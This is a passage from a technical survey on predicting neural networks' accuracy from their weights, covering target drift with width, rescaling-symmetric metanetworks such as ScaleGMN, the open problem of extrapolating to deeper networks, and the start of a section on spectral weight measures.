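A wider network has more capacity and usually fits its data better, so the quantity to be predicted also changes with width. Ma and colleagues call this the drift of the prediction target. They measured it on two zoos of CNNs with 16 to 512 filters per layer, trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They drew the learning rate, weight decay, dropout and other settings from the same distribution at every width. The table shows how much median accuracy rose from its value at 16 filters. The last column gives the share of 512-filter networks whose accuracy fell within the central 98% of accuracies at 16 filters.

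| Zoo | Median shift, 32 filters | Median shift, 128 filters | Median shift, 512 filters | Share within the old range, 512 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SP | +3.1 points | +11.2 points | +15.4 points | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, μP | +2.2 points | +5.3 points | +6.2 points | 86% |
| SVHN, SP | 0.0 points | +13.0 points | +19.7 points | 70% |
| SVHN, μP | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | +0.2 points | 85% |

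The target, accuracy, drifts much more with width under SP, probably in part because of the training settings. A given learning rate has a larger effect on a wide SP network, so settings that leave a 16-filter network undertrained after a few epochs may train a 512-filter network adequately.

A predictor fitted only on 16-filter networks has no examples of this trend. It could still succeed if a wide network computes a function similar to that of a narrow training network made with a better recipe. But roughly one-third of wide SP networks have accuracies outside the range of the training set, and most of these are unlikely to have such a match.

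If drift makes every prediction too low by the same amount d, and the true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, then R² falls by (d/s)². A shortfall of 15.4 points with a standard deviation of 15 points would lower R² from a perfect 1 to −0.05.

Target drift doesn't explain all of the error on wider networks, though. The GMN that ranked 512-filter CNNs well but estimated their accuracies badly was tested on μP networks, whose median accuracy was only 6.2 points above that of the training networks. Recalibration raised its R² by 2.13. A uniform shift of 6.2 points could explain that gain only if the accuracies had a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the spread is much larger in a zoo that mixes failed and working networks. Most of the error must have come from how the GMN processed the wider weights.

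Two other observations support this. Ma and colleagues' unmodified GMNs also got worse on wider INRs when the task was to identify the digit that an INR represents, and that digit does not depend on the INR's width. The GMNs even failed on artificially widened copies of networks, which compute the same function as the originals and so have the same accuracy.

### Many predictors fit the training networks equally well

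A predictor can estimate accuracy by giving each hidden neuron a score and adding the scores up. A second predictor could multiply the average score by 16. On networks with one hidden layer of 16 neurons, the two always make the same prediction, so they have the same R², τ and validation error. If the average score is 0.03, both predict an accuracy of 0.48. At width 512, with the same average score, the second still predicts 0.48 but the first predicts 15.4, which is impossible for an accuracy. A third predictor that multiplies the average by 4√n, where n is the width, would also predict 0.48 at width 16, but 2.7 at width 512.

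No amount of data at width 16 can distinguish these three. The predictor's architecture and chance determine which one training produces. Choosing among trained predictors by validation score doesn't help if the validation networks also have width 16. Adding a second width to the training set would rule out some candidates, but a flexible predictor can fit two widths and still make wrong predictions at a third.

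The same problem occurs in graph neural networks generally, where researchers have studied it for longer. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, use the example of counting a graph's edges. A simple graph network can do this at any size by adding up the number of neighbours of every node and halving the total. But if every training graph has 10 nodes and 4 edges, the network fits the data equally well by ignoring the edges and adding 0.4 for every node. On a graph with 20 nodes and 30 edges, the first method gives 30 and the second gives 8. The second also has the smaller coefficient (0.4 against 0.5), so a penalty on large weights would favour the wrong method. Yehudai and colleagues prove that training a one-layer network on a dataset with too little variety produces, with probability 1, a solution that fails at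 other sizes, and that standard penalties on the weights do not generally fix this.

Their main theorem concerns the local surroundings of each node. The 1-pattern of a node is its own label and the number of its neighbours that have each label. Without labels, this is the number of neighbours. The 2-pattern adds the 1-patterns of the neighbours, and so on. After d rounds of message passing, a graph network's output for a node can depend only on the node's d-pattern. The theorem assumes that every large graph contains a node whose d-pattern never occurs in the small graphs. If a network of depth d can solve a task that requires predicting a number for each whole graph, at all sizes, then there is another network, at most three layers deeper, that is perfect on the small graphs and wrong by any chosen amount on the large ones.

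The theorem shows that such bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Yehudai and colleagues generated random graphs and labelled them with a randomly chosen graph network, which guaranteed that a solution that works at every size existed. They trained other networks on graphs with 40 to 50 nodes, connecting each pair of nodes with probability 0.3. The error on new graphs of that size was practically zero, but it grew steadily on graphs of up to 150 nodes. The number of neighbours per node mattered much more than the number of nodes, as the error grew much less when they lowered the connection probability in larger graphs to keep the average number of neighbours constant. On 100-node graphs, the error was lowest at a probability of 0.15, which gives nodes about as many neighbours as they had in training.

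Widening a neural network is the unfavourable case. A hidden neuron between two other hidden layers is connected to every neuron in both, so it has 32 neighbours at width 16 and 1,024 at width 512. No such neuron in the wider network therefore has a pattern that occurred in training, so widening always meets the theorem's condition.

This is an analogy, not a proof, because the theorem covers graphs whose nodes have a finite set of labels and whose edges carry no values, whereas a GMN reads weights from the edges. Ma and colleagues note that results for ordinary graphs don't transfer directly, because input networks have their own structure and symmetries. The weights could even help with extrapolation, because they shrink as the number of neighbours grows, so a quantity such as their sum of squares stays constant. An unweighted graph has no comparable quantity.

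Results on real graphs are also less uniform than the theorem might suggest. Yehudai and colleagues trained on the smallest half of the graphs in seven datasets of molecules and social networks and tested on the largest tenth. Average accuracy was 70.0% on small graphs and 63.5% on large ones. Accuracy fell by 7 to 16 points on five datasets and did not fall on the other two. The difference in local patterns did not predict these drops well. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.16 for a molecule dataset where accuracy fell almost 10 points and 0.48 for a protein dataset where accuracy did not fall.

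The type of task also matters. *GraphUniverse* (2025) reports that networks trained on graphs with 50 to 200 nodes lost only about 2% on graphs with up to 700 nodes when assigning each node to a community. When the task was to count the triangles in a whole graph, a standard message-passing network that had solved it at the training sizes failed on larger graphs, while two designs with more global components did not. Accuracy prediction is also a whole-graph task, and most GMNs are standard message-passing networks.

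*When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) reports that giving more weight to large graphs in training lowered the error on sizes outside the training range but raised it on sizes inside. Training error stayed near zero as the mix of graph sizes changed. No agreed measure predicts when transfer will work. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists which structural statistics control transfer between graph sizes as an open question.

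*Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) gives an overview of a theoretical approach that does offer guarantees, which compares graphs of different sizes through a common limit they approach as they grow. Networks trained under μP have such a limit, and Ma and colleagues put the difference between a network of width n and the limit at order 1/√n. Networks trained under SP with a fixed learning rate have no limit, because their outputs grow without bound. If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/width, a limit exists, but the hidden layers barely learn from the data in that limit.

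## Does building in neuron-rescaling symmetry help with size?

Scaling up a network means adding neurons or layers. Rescaling a neuron means multiplying its incoming weights and bias by some factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, which changes neither the number of neurons nor the function the network computes. Several recent predictors build in this rescaling symmetry, and the "scale" in some of their names refers to it, not to network size.

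### One function, many sets of weights

Suppose a ReLU neuron has no bias, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. It computes 3·ReLU(2x), which is 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise. With weights of 8 and 0.75, it computes the same function, but the mean weight rises from 2.5 to 4.375. A predictor that reads average weights therefore receives different inputs for two networks that behave identically.

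*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rescaling formula, which has a separate positive factor for every hidden neuron. A ReLU network from the Small CNN Zoo has 48 hidden filters and so 48 free factors, while a version with 512 filters per layer has 1,536. Rescaling gives infinitely many equivalent networks because each factor can be any positive number, whereas reordering the neurons gives only finitely many.

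The activation function determines which rescaling factors are possible. ReLU allows any positive factor, because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) when a is positive. Leaky ReLU, a variant that outputs small negative values for negative inputs, does too. Tanh and sine allow only a factor of −1 (a sign flip). For example, tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), but tanh(2x) is not 2·tanh(x), because tanh(2x) never exceeds 1 and 2·tanh(x) can.

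Training doesn't remove this ambiguity. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024), in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, found that the size of the weights and biases varied considerably within the layers of ReLU networks from the Small CNN Zoo. In the zoo's tanh networks, and in INRs with sine activations, positive and negative signs were about equally common.

### How ScaleGMN works

The same paper introduced ScaleGMN, a graph metanetwork with both permutation symmetry and rescaling symmetry. Rescaling a ReLU network multiplies the bias of each hidden neuron i by a factor qᵢ and the weight from neuron j to neuron i by qᵢ/qⱼ. When its input network is rescaled this way, the numbers ScaleGMN stores for each neuron and edge change by the same factors at every step, until the readout removes the factors.

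1. Initial features. ScaleGMN multiplies each bias and each weight by a learned list of numbers and adds nothing. Adding a constant would break the symmetry: 8 is four times 2, but 8 + 1 is not four times 2 + 1. ScaleGMN also skips the usual standardisation of inputs, because subtracting a mean has the same effect.

2. Messages. The message from neuron j to neuron i is based on the product of the neighbour's numbers and the edge's numbers. The factors multiply to qⱼ × qᵢ/qⱼ = qᵢ, so the neighbour's factor cancels. In the example above, the hidden neuron receives 2 before rescaling and 8 after, but the output neuron receives 3 × 2 = 6 before and 0.75 × 8 = 6 after.

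3. Updates. Neuron i adds up its messages and joins the total to its own numbers, which gives a list x that changes by qᵢ. An ordinary neural network applied to x would generally not change by the same factor. ScaleGMN therefore applies it to x/‖x‖, the list divided by its length, which is the same for any positive qᵢ. It then multiplies the result by a linear function of x, which restores the factor. For sign flips, it uses absolute values instead of dividing by the length, or adds a network's outputs for x and −x.

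4. Readout. ScaleGMN divides each hidden neuron's list by its length, which removes qᵢ for good, passes it through an ordinary network and adds up the results over all hidden neurons. It combines this sum with the numbers of the input and output neurons, which have no such symmetry, and computes the prediction.

Dividing by the length loses little useful information because it preserves the ratios between a neuron's numbers. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues prove that a ScaleGMN that passes messages in both directions and has flexible enough components can reproduce the outputs and gradients of any feedforward network it reads. The design does not cover skip connections, normalisation layers or the extra symmetries of softmax, so it can't yet exploit all the symmetries of a ResNet or a transformer.

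### Gains at a fixed size

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues split two datasets of the Small CNN Zoo by activation function and used Kendall's τ to measure how well each predictor ranked unseen networks by accuracy. Every network had the same architecture, with 4,970 parameters.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10, ReLU | SVHN, ReLU | CIFAR-10, tanh | SVHN, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer statistics | 0.914 | 0.846 | 0.914 | 0.844 |
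| Best of three predictors with permutation symmetry only | 0.927 | 0.864 | 0.934 | 0.862 |
| ScaleGMN, forward messages only | 0.928 | 0.869 | 0.942 | 0.874 |
| ScaleGMN, both directions | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.943 | 0.866 |

The forward version scored between 0.0006 and 0.012 higher than the best predictor without rescaling symmetry. Even with the largest gain, it ordered only about 0.6% more pairs of networks correctly. On CIFAR-10 with ReLU, the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. The gains were larger for tanh networks, where the symmetry consists only of sign flips.

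Building in rescaling symmetry helped much more when the task was to classify the image stored in an INR. Classification accuracy rose from 68.9% to 80.5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 91.4% to 96.6% on MNIST. The image depends on exactly what the INR computes, so the classifier benefits from recognising equivalent networks. A predictor of a network's accuracy benefits less because it can rely on the rough distribution of the weights, as the 2020 shuffling experiment showed.

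A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary predictor on randomly rescaled copies of its input networks. With sign flips, this raised the Fashion-MNIST accuracy of four such predictors by 1.3 to 4.4 points, but they remained well below ScaleGMN. With positive factors, it lowered τ on the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks from 0.927 to 0.891 for the best ordinary predictor, and two others also got worse. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that positive factors have no upper limit, so no set of random copies is guaranteed to cover enough of them.

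### Why the two-directional version overflows

In the forward version, messages only travel from the input towards the output, so a neuron in an early layer receives nothing from later layers. Sending messages backwards as well is difficult for ReLU networks. When neuron i receives a message from neuron j in the next layer, rescaling multiplies the weight between them by qⱼ/qᵢ and neuron j's numbers by qⱼ, so their product is multiplied by qⱼ²/qᵢ instead of the required qᵢ.

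ScaleGMN solves this by using the reciprocal of the weight, which rescaling multiplies by qᵢ/qⱼ. In the example, the outgoing weight falls from 3 to 0.75, so its reciprocal rises from 1/3 to 4/3, the same fourfold increase as for the incoming weight. Sign flips don't require reciprocals, because dividing by −1 is the same as multiplying by −1.

Many trained weights are close to zero, so their reciprocals are very large (100,000 for a weight of 0.00001). Kalogeropoulos and colleagues often ran into numerical instability with the two-directional version, although they were able to train it on the zoo's ReLU networks. Ma and colleagues left it out of their accuracy-prediction tests because the reciprocals in their CNN zoos caused overflows during training. The omission matters little for accuracy prediction, since the table shows no consistent advantage for the two-directional version.

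Greater width should make the overflow worse. A layer connecting 512 filters to 512 others has 1,024 times as many weights as one connecting 16 to 16, and a typical starting weight is 5.7 times smaller, so if the weights are normally distributed, the largest reciprocal of a weight is several thousand times larger.

### Two other designs

*Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (Tran, Tran-Huu and colleagues, 2024) builds the same symmetries into a predictor that doesn't use a graph. The predictor, Monomial-NFN, is named after monomial matrices, which have exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column and so reorder and rescale neurons in one operation. Each Monomial-NFN layer updates a weight between two hidden layers of the input network using only that weight's previous value. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the predictor can express.

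On the zoo's tanh networks, Monomial-NFN reached a τ of 0.939, compared with 0.933 for the best predictor with only permutation symmetry, and used as few as half the parameters. On unmodified ReLU networks, it only matched that predictor. When the team randomly rescaled those networks by factors of up to a million, Monomial-NFN's τ stayed about the same, while the other predictors got worse.

Tran and colleagues say that Monomial-NFN can process the weights of large networks, by which they mean that it needs few parameters. They define it for one architecture at a time and did not test it on unseen sizes. Ma and colleagues describe it as limited to a fixed width and depth. Its number of learned parameters doesn't depend on the width of the hidden layers, so it might be possible to apply a trained Monomial-NFN to a wider network, but not to a deeper one.

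*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand et al., 2026) tries to loosen these restrictions. In a strictly equivariant layer, rescaling the input network by some factors rescales the layer's output by the same factors. A quasi-equivariant layer may rescale its output by different factors, as long as the output still represents the same function. The paper builds one by multiplying a strict layer's output by factors close to 1, which a small network computes from statistics of the weights.

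Adding such layers to Monomial-NFN raised τ on the zoo's ReLU networks from 0.922 to 0.926 with 3.9% more parameters. Enlarging Monomial-NFN by 69% raised it only to 0.923. On small transformers, adding the layers raised τ by 0.004 to 0.006. None of the experiments tested the predictor on larger networks than it was trained on, and the team has not yet applied the idea to graph metanetworks.

It's not clear where these gains come from. As the paper says, rescaling must not change the final prediction. If the extra factors are a valid rescaling and all the other layers respect the symmetry exactly, the factors cancel before the prediction. They can therefore help only if the implementation departs from the definition, for example by giving different factors to different features of the same neuron.

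### What the symmetry leaves out

Rescaling symmetry does little for size extrapolation because it relates networks of the same width. Rescaling can change a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights from 2 and 3 to 8 and 0.75, but it can't add a neuron. Splitting the neuron into two copies, each with an outgoing weight of 1.5, also preserves the function, but a predictor with rescaling symmetry may still treat the wider network differently. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) makes the similar point that, for measures computed from weights, invariance to rescaling does not guarantee invariance to other changes that preserve the function.

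Rescaling also can't undo the shrinking of weights in wider networks, because width changes the product of the weights along a path from input to output and rescaling never does (in the example, 2 × 3 = 8 × 0.75 = 6). With two hidden layers, the hidden and output weights shrink but the input weights don't, so this product starts out 32 times smaller at width 512 than at width 16. The symmetry of tanh networks is even less useful, since it only flips signs and doesn't change the size of any weight.

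ScaleGMN reduces one source of drift, the growth of a neuron's summed messages with width. In ScaleGMN, unlike in an ordinary GMN, a zero weight between two hidden layers produces a zero message. Between widths 16 and 512, the sum grows about 5.7-fold instead of 32-fold if the messages reflect the absolute size of the weights, and barely grows if they keep the weights' random signs.

Two other sums still grow with width. The first is the sum of messages to each output neuron, because an ordinary network computes these messages and can return a nonzero value for a zero weight. The second is the readout, which divides each hidden neuron's vector by its length and then adds the vectors up, so the total grows with the number of neurons. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tried another readout that uses only the output neurons, but the messages to those neurons still grow with width. Building in the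 symmetry also doesn't address how training settings affect wide networks, or the tendency of wider networks to be more accurate.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues did not test ScaleGMN on unseen sizes, but Ma and colleagues did. In their tests, a forward ScaleGMN ranked CNNs 32 times wider than those it was trained on fairly well, but estimated their accuracies worse than guessing the average. One fix, multiplying every weight by its fan-in, is compatible with rescaling symmetry because the fan-in is the same for all the weights in a layer.

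## Can a predictor extrapolate to deeper networks?

No published test shows that a predictor can extrapolate to deeper networks. After redesigning their predictors to multiply weights by fan-in and average layer by layer, Ma and colleagues obtained steady predictions on networks up to 42 times wider than those in training, but these changes and their theory deal only with width. The researchers call depth "untouched" and say it is unclear whether similarly simple changes would work for it.

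### Adding a layer that changes nothing

A ReLU network can gain a layer without changing its function, because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. The earlier example network computes 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(−x). At x = 1, its two hidden neurons output 2 and 0. We can insert a second hidden layer of two neurons, each of which multiplies the matching old output by 1 and the other by 0, with no bias. The new layer also outputs 2 and 0, so the network still computes 6, but its list of weights grows from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (2, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5).

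Whether the trick works depends on the activation function. It fails with tanh because applying tanh a second time changes the value: tanh(1) is 0.762, but tanh(0.762) is 0.642. In networks with skip connections, which add a block's output to its input, a version of the trick works with any activation, because a block whose last weights are all zero adds nothing.

Splitting every neuron into two copies that share its outgoing weight widens a network without changing its function, and inserting an identity layer looks like the depth equivalent. But it is harder to build a predictor that gives the same output before and after the insertion than before and after the split. Split neurons resemble the originals, so an average over the layer stays the same, whereas an inserted identity layer resembles nothing else in the network. At width 512 it consists of 512 ones and 261,632 zeros, which training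 would hardly ever produce. Copying an existing layer would be a closer analogue, but it generally changes the function. For example, a layer that doubles its input quadruples it when repeated.

Because layers come in a fixed order, averaging over them discards information that matters, whereas averaging over the interchangeable neurons within a layer discards only their arbitrary order.

### What the extra layer does to the prediction

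Suppose a predictor reduces each layer to one number and gets 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for a three-layer network. It could predict an accuracy of 0.6 by adding the numbers, by multiplying their average by 3, or by passing the list to a small network that has learned to return 0.6. The first two methods always give the same result for three-layer networks.

The predictors behave differently when a fourth layer is added. If its number is 0.2, the sum rises to 0.8 and the average stays at 0.2, so the second predictor still gives 0.6. If its number is 0, the sum is unchanged, but the average falls to 0.15 and the second prediction to 0.45. The third predictor cannot take a fourth number. Training on three-layer networks does not determine what number an identity layer gets, and inserting one may also change the numbers of its neighbours, because they now receive different messages.

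Most published designs run into one of these problems. Unterthiner and colleagues compute 14 statistics per layer, so their predictor takes 56 for a four-layer network, and a fifth layer would make 70. Ma and colleagues' redesigned predictors concatenate one average per hidden layer, and their best design also learns separate matrices for each layer, so it has none for layers that weren't in its training networks. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues had trouble even with one fixed architecture, ResNet-18. They concatenated the layers within each block, but some blocks contain two more layers than others, so they gave each type of block its own learned conversion. For more varied architectures, they suggest padding to a fixed number of slots, which sets a maximum depth, or pooling the layers along with labels for their positions.

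When a predictor pools over all parameters, adding depth dilutes the final layer, as adding width does, but more slowly. A fourth convolutional layer in the Small CNN Zoo design would reduce the final layer's share of the parameters only from 3.4% to 2.3%.

A recurrent network can read networks of any depth because it takes in one layer at a time and updates a running summary. Unterthiner and colleagues mention that Yak, Gonzalvo and Mazzawi used one for this reason in 2019, to predict how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Its inputs came from running the networks on training examples, not from the weights. A recurrent network can still make wrong predictions at depths it wasn't trained on.

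### Layer numbers and message passing

A graph metanetwork usually needs position labels, since without them it would treat neurons in different layers as interchangeable. If the labels are learned vectors, one per layer number, a predictor trained on four-layer networks has only an untrained, random vector for layer five. A formula, such as sines and cosines of the layer number, can label every layer, but the predictor has not learned how to use the new values. Relative positions (layer 2 of 4 and layer 20 of 40 both become 0.5) keep the labels in the range seen in training. However, using them assumes that layers at the same relative position do similar work at every depth, which may not be true.

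Message passing has a related limit, because information moves only one layer along the graph in each round. Three rounds let the first layer of a four-layer network influence the last, but in a twelve-layer network they cover only about a quarter of the way. A predictor that reuses the same functions in every round could run more rounds on deeper networks, but its node features would go through the update step more times than in training. Doubling the depth would also roughly quadruple the computation, because it doubles both the number of edges and the number of rounds needed.

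In the graphs that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built, the two most distant nodes are 18 steps apart for a ResNet-18 and 27 for a vision transformer with 21 million parameters. Memory limited their standard GMN to three rounds on the ResNets and one on the transformers. The short reach mattered little on the ResNets, where the GMN's τ for accuracy was 0.900, against 0.902 for their layer-merging design. On the transformers, the GMN reached only 0.804, below both simple per-layer statistics (0.877) and the best merged design (0.940). All the networks in each test had the same depth, so the scores show how limited reach can hurt prediction at a familiar depth, but not what happens at a new one.

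### Tests on networks of several depths

No team appears to have trained an accuracy predictor on shallow networks and tested it on networks that were deeper but otherwise alike. Several model zoos contain networks of different depths that could be used for this, but each existing test either varies something else along with depth or includes every depth in the training set.

The largest jump in depth is still the one Unterthiner and colleagues tested in 2020, from four-layer CNNs to 32-layer ResNets, but much else changed besides depth. Their test of width was cleaner. They trained fully connected networks with 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer on CIFAR-10, and a predictor fitted at width 8 had a τ of 0.757 at width 16, 0.651 at width 32 and 0.555 at width 64. They did not run a similar series for depth.

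Neither Kofinas and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues held out the deeper networks in their zoos. Han and colleagues list a collection of 320,000 CNNs with three to five layers. Eilertsen and colleagues built it in 2020, mainly to predict training settings rather than accuracy. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) reports predictions of performance from weight statistics for ResNet-18s, which all have the same depth.

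The most relevant test is in *Interfaces and Modules* (October 2026), for which Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes. The networks cover 100 architectures with two, three, four or six layers, each trained with the same 12 recipes. The predictors had to estimate each network's average loss on each of 20 groups of classes, for clean, blurred and noisy images, which makes 60 numbers per network.

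Their own predictor, the Universal Weight Encoder (UWE), treats neurons that must be reordered together as one unit and lets all units exchange information directly, however many layers lie between them. They trained it on 43 architectures with at most 2.12 million parameters. One test set had seven new architectures that every competing method could handle, and the other had eight larger ones with 2.8 to 9.1 million parameters. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE, lower is better) and τ. In the table, "neural graphs" refers to the graph network of Kofinas and colleagues, with two readouts.

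| Predictor | Smaller test set: MSE | Smaller test set: τ | Larger test set: MSE | Larger test set: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the training average | 0.972 | – | 1.551 | – |
| Neural graphs, output neurons only | 0.526 | 0.502 | 1.032 | 0.580 |
| Neural graphs, average of all neurons | 0.441 | 0.546 | 1.149 | 0.511 |
| UWE, 73,000 parameters | 0.279 | 0.710 | 0.536 | 0.716 |
| UWE, 3.5 million parameters | 0.223 | 0.797 | 0.509 | 0.754 |

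UWE's ranking was only slightly worse on larger networks, but its error more than doubled, and as a share of the error from guessing the average it rose from 23% to 33%. The two neural-graph rows fit the dilution argument, because averaging over all neurons was better on the smaller architectures and worse on the larger ones. However, each result comes from a single training run, so a gap of this size could be partly chance.

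These scores are weak evidence about the effect of depth alone. Kozyra and Bronstein separated the test sets by parameter count, which in this zoo depends mostly on width. Their formula for the parameter count implies that the smallest network has three layers and a width of 64, and the largest has six layers and a width of 384. Depth doubles while width grows sixfold, and the count depends on the square of the width. Kozyra and Bronstein also computed τ separately within each architecture, so no ranking compared a deep network with a shallow one.

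Removing the direct exchange between distant units from the smaller UWE lowered τ from 0.72 to 0.44 on the larger networks and from 0.71 to 0.33 on the test set of smaller networks. Long-range communication therefore matters a great deal, though apparently no more for larger networks than for smaller ones. In a second ablation, removing the labels for operation types, layer positions and similar features barely changed the error on smaller networks (from 0.28 to 0.27) but raised it from 0.54 to 0.75 on larger ones. Position labels evidently didn't prevent transfer to larger networks here, but the experiment removed all the labels together, so it can't show what the layer positions contributed.

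Kalogeropoulos and colleagues varied depth from 6 to 12 layers in their mixed-size transformer zoo. On unseen architectures of familiar size, their best design had a τ of 0.863 and an R² of 0.962, compared with 0.795 and 0.554 for per-layer statistics. They also set aside the nine largest architectures, with 60 to 86 million parameters, as a separate test set. This test set can't isolate depth either, because every network in the zoo with more than 60 million parameters is at least 704 units wide and has at least nine layers.

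This zoo would suit a depth test, however, because each network is a cut-down copy of a 12-layer pretrained transformer that keeps the first few layers and is then trained further. Someone could hold width fixed, train a predictor on the 6- to 8-layer versions and test it on the 12-layer ones.

### Generating weights for deeper networks

Researchers have studied depth more directly in the reverse task. A graph hypernetwork takes a description of an architecture, with one node for each operation such as a convolution, and outputs a full set of weights for it. In *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021) trained one called GHN-2 on a million architectures, without using any already trained networks. At each step, GHN-2 generated weights for a few architectures, and the team ran the resulting networks on images and updated GHN-2 to reduce their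 classification error.

The training architectures had 4 to 18 cells (blocks of several operations) and 16 to 128 channels. One test set contained wide architectures with 128 to 1,216 channels, and another contained deep ones with 10 to 36 cells. The table compares the generated weights with weights trained by SGD.

| Source of the weights | Familiar architectures | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
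| CIFAR-10 accuracy: GHN-2 | 66.9% | 64.0% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy: SGD, 5 epochs | 69.2% | 71.2% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy: SGD, 50 epochs | 88.5% | 88.9% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet top-5 accuracy: GHN-2 | 27.2% | 19.4% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet top-5 accuracy: SGD, 5,000 steps | 25.6% | 26.2% | 13.2% |

On deep architectures, GHN-2 lost 6.4 points of accuracy for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the network's five best guesses) for ImageNet. Much of that drop may be due to the architectures themselves, since SGD also did worse on them, by 12.5 points after five epochs and 4.0 after fifty. The accuracy that a predictor has to estimate can therefore fall with depth, whereas it usually rises with width. The deep set also overlaps in depth with the training set, because its architectures with 10 to 18 cells are no deeper than some that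 GHN-2 was trained on.

GHN-2 has two features that address long graphs. It updates the nodes in the order the network would execute them, so a single pass carries information from the input to the output at any depth. It also adds direct links between nodes up to 50 steps apart, with less weight on longer links. Removing these links lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 61.5% on familiar architectures and from 56.8% to 53.9% on average across the sets of unfamiliar architectures.

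Knyazev, Hwang and Lacoste-Julien (2023), in *Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?*, replaced the step-by-step pass with a transformer and enlarged the hypernetwork from 2.3 million to as many as 654 million parameters. The new version, GHN-3, predicted weights for ResNet-50, which was not among the training architectures. Without any training, these weights reached 20.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 1.1% for weights from GHN-2 and 76.1% for ninety epochs of ordinary training.

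These results show that a graph-based model can process longer chains of operations than it was trained on without failing outright, which is encouraging for predictors that work on whole layers. But generating weights is in one respect easier than reading them. A generator needs to find only one workable set of weights for each architecture, and those weights can resemble the ones it produced in training. GHN-2 does this for width by repeating a block of at most 64 by 64 channels, so a layer with 1,216 channels consists largely of copies. A predictor has to work on whatever weights training has produced, good or bad, including kinds that no shallow network contains. Hypernetworks also receive no weights as input, so they avoid the drift in weight values that misleads predictors.

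Knyazev and colleagues used GHN-2 to predict accuracy by fitting a simple regression to its averaged node features. This method ranked architectures better than a predictor designed for that purpose. But the test architectures were similar to those GHN-2 was trained on, and the inputs described only the architecture, so the method can't distinguish a good training run from a bad one of the same design.

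### A training rule for depth

Ma and colleagues' predictors worked best when the input networks followed μP. A comparable rule for depth would have to keep the combined effect of all layers stable as their number grows. In a network with skip connections, each of L blocks adds its output to a running total. If the input and every block's output have a variance of 1 and the blocks start out independent, the total has a variance of 1 + L, which is 13 for 12 blocks and 49 for 48. Multiplying each block's output by 1/√L keeps the variance at 2 for any depth. Training aligns some contributions with one another, and the size of their sum grows in proportion to L rather than √L, so with Adam the learning rate also has to be multiplied by 1/√L.

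Greg Yang and three colleagues proposed a rule of this kind, called Depth-μP, in 2023. It gives a well-behaved limit when each block contains one layer. For blocks with several layers, as in transformers, they found fundamental limitations in every such limit.

Such a rule could therefore do for depth part of what μP does for width, at least for some networks with skip connections. The plain CNNs of the Small CNN Zoo have no skip connections, so the rule wouldn't apply to them. The two transformer zoos from 2026 used the same set of learning rates at every depth, so we can't tell from them whether a depth rule would help.

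The predictor would need changes too. A depth rule shrinks each block's contribution as blocks are added, so the predictor would have to multiply that contribution by √L, where L is the number of blocks, much as it multiplies weights by fan-in to handle width. It would also need relative layer positions and an average over layers that accounts for their order. Ma and colleagues also have a theoretical guarantee that predictions carry over to wider networks. For networks with several hidden layers, it covers only comparisons between networks of the same depth, so extending it to different depths would require a new proof.

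## What has been read directly from the weights of large models?

Researchers have scored models with up to 397 billion parameters from their weights without extrapolating from small networks. Some applied a fixed formula, which needs no collection of networks to train on. Others trained classifiers on large models, usually many variants of one base model, or fed learned inputs through a network and read its outputs. Only the formulas have covered a wide range of model sizes, and it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to model size alone.

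### Eigenvalues and the power-law exponent

Spectral measures use the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. Each eigenvalue is the square of the factor by which the layer stretches its input along one direction. A layer that triples its input along one of these directions and leaves it unchanged along another has eigenvalues of 9 and 1.

Eigenvalues depend much less on width than single weights do. In a square layer with the usual initialization variance of 1/fan-in, they lie between about 0 and 4 at any large width. Reordering the neurons doesn't change them, but rescaling individual neurons does.

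Training pushes some eigenvalues far above this band. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, describe the upper tail with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues near λ is proportional to λ^−α. Eigenvalues near 10 are a hundredth as common as those near 1 when α = 2, and a ten-thousandth as common when α = 4, so a smaller exponent means more very large eigenvalues. According to the underlying theory, which Martin and Mahoney took from statistical physics, a small α is a sign that the layer has learned correlations at many scales, so better models should have smaller exponents. Martin and colleagues expect values from 2 to 4 in well-trained networks. Values far above 6 usually mean that a power law fits badly.

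The WeightWatcher software picks the cutoff above which a power law best fits a layer's eigenvalues, then estimates the power law's exponent, α. To score a whole network, it multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of that layer's largest eigenvalue and averages the products. Computing this weighted exponent requires no data, labels or training.

### Ranking models within one family

Martin and colleagues compared the weighted exponent with the published ImageNet accuracies of several families of image networks. The simpler "largest eigenvalue" measure in the table averages the logarithm of each layer's largest eigenvalue and ignores α. The table gives absolute values of τ because lower scores go with higher accuracy.

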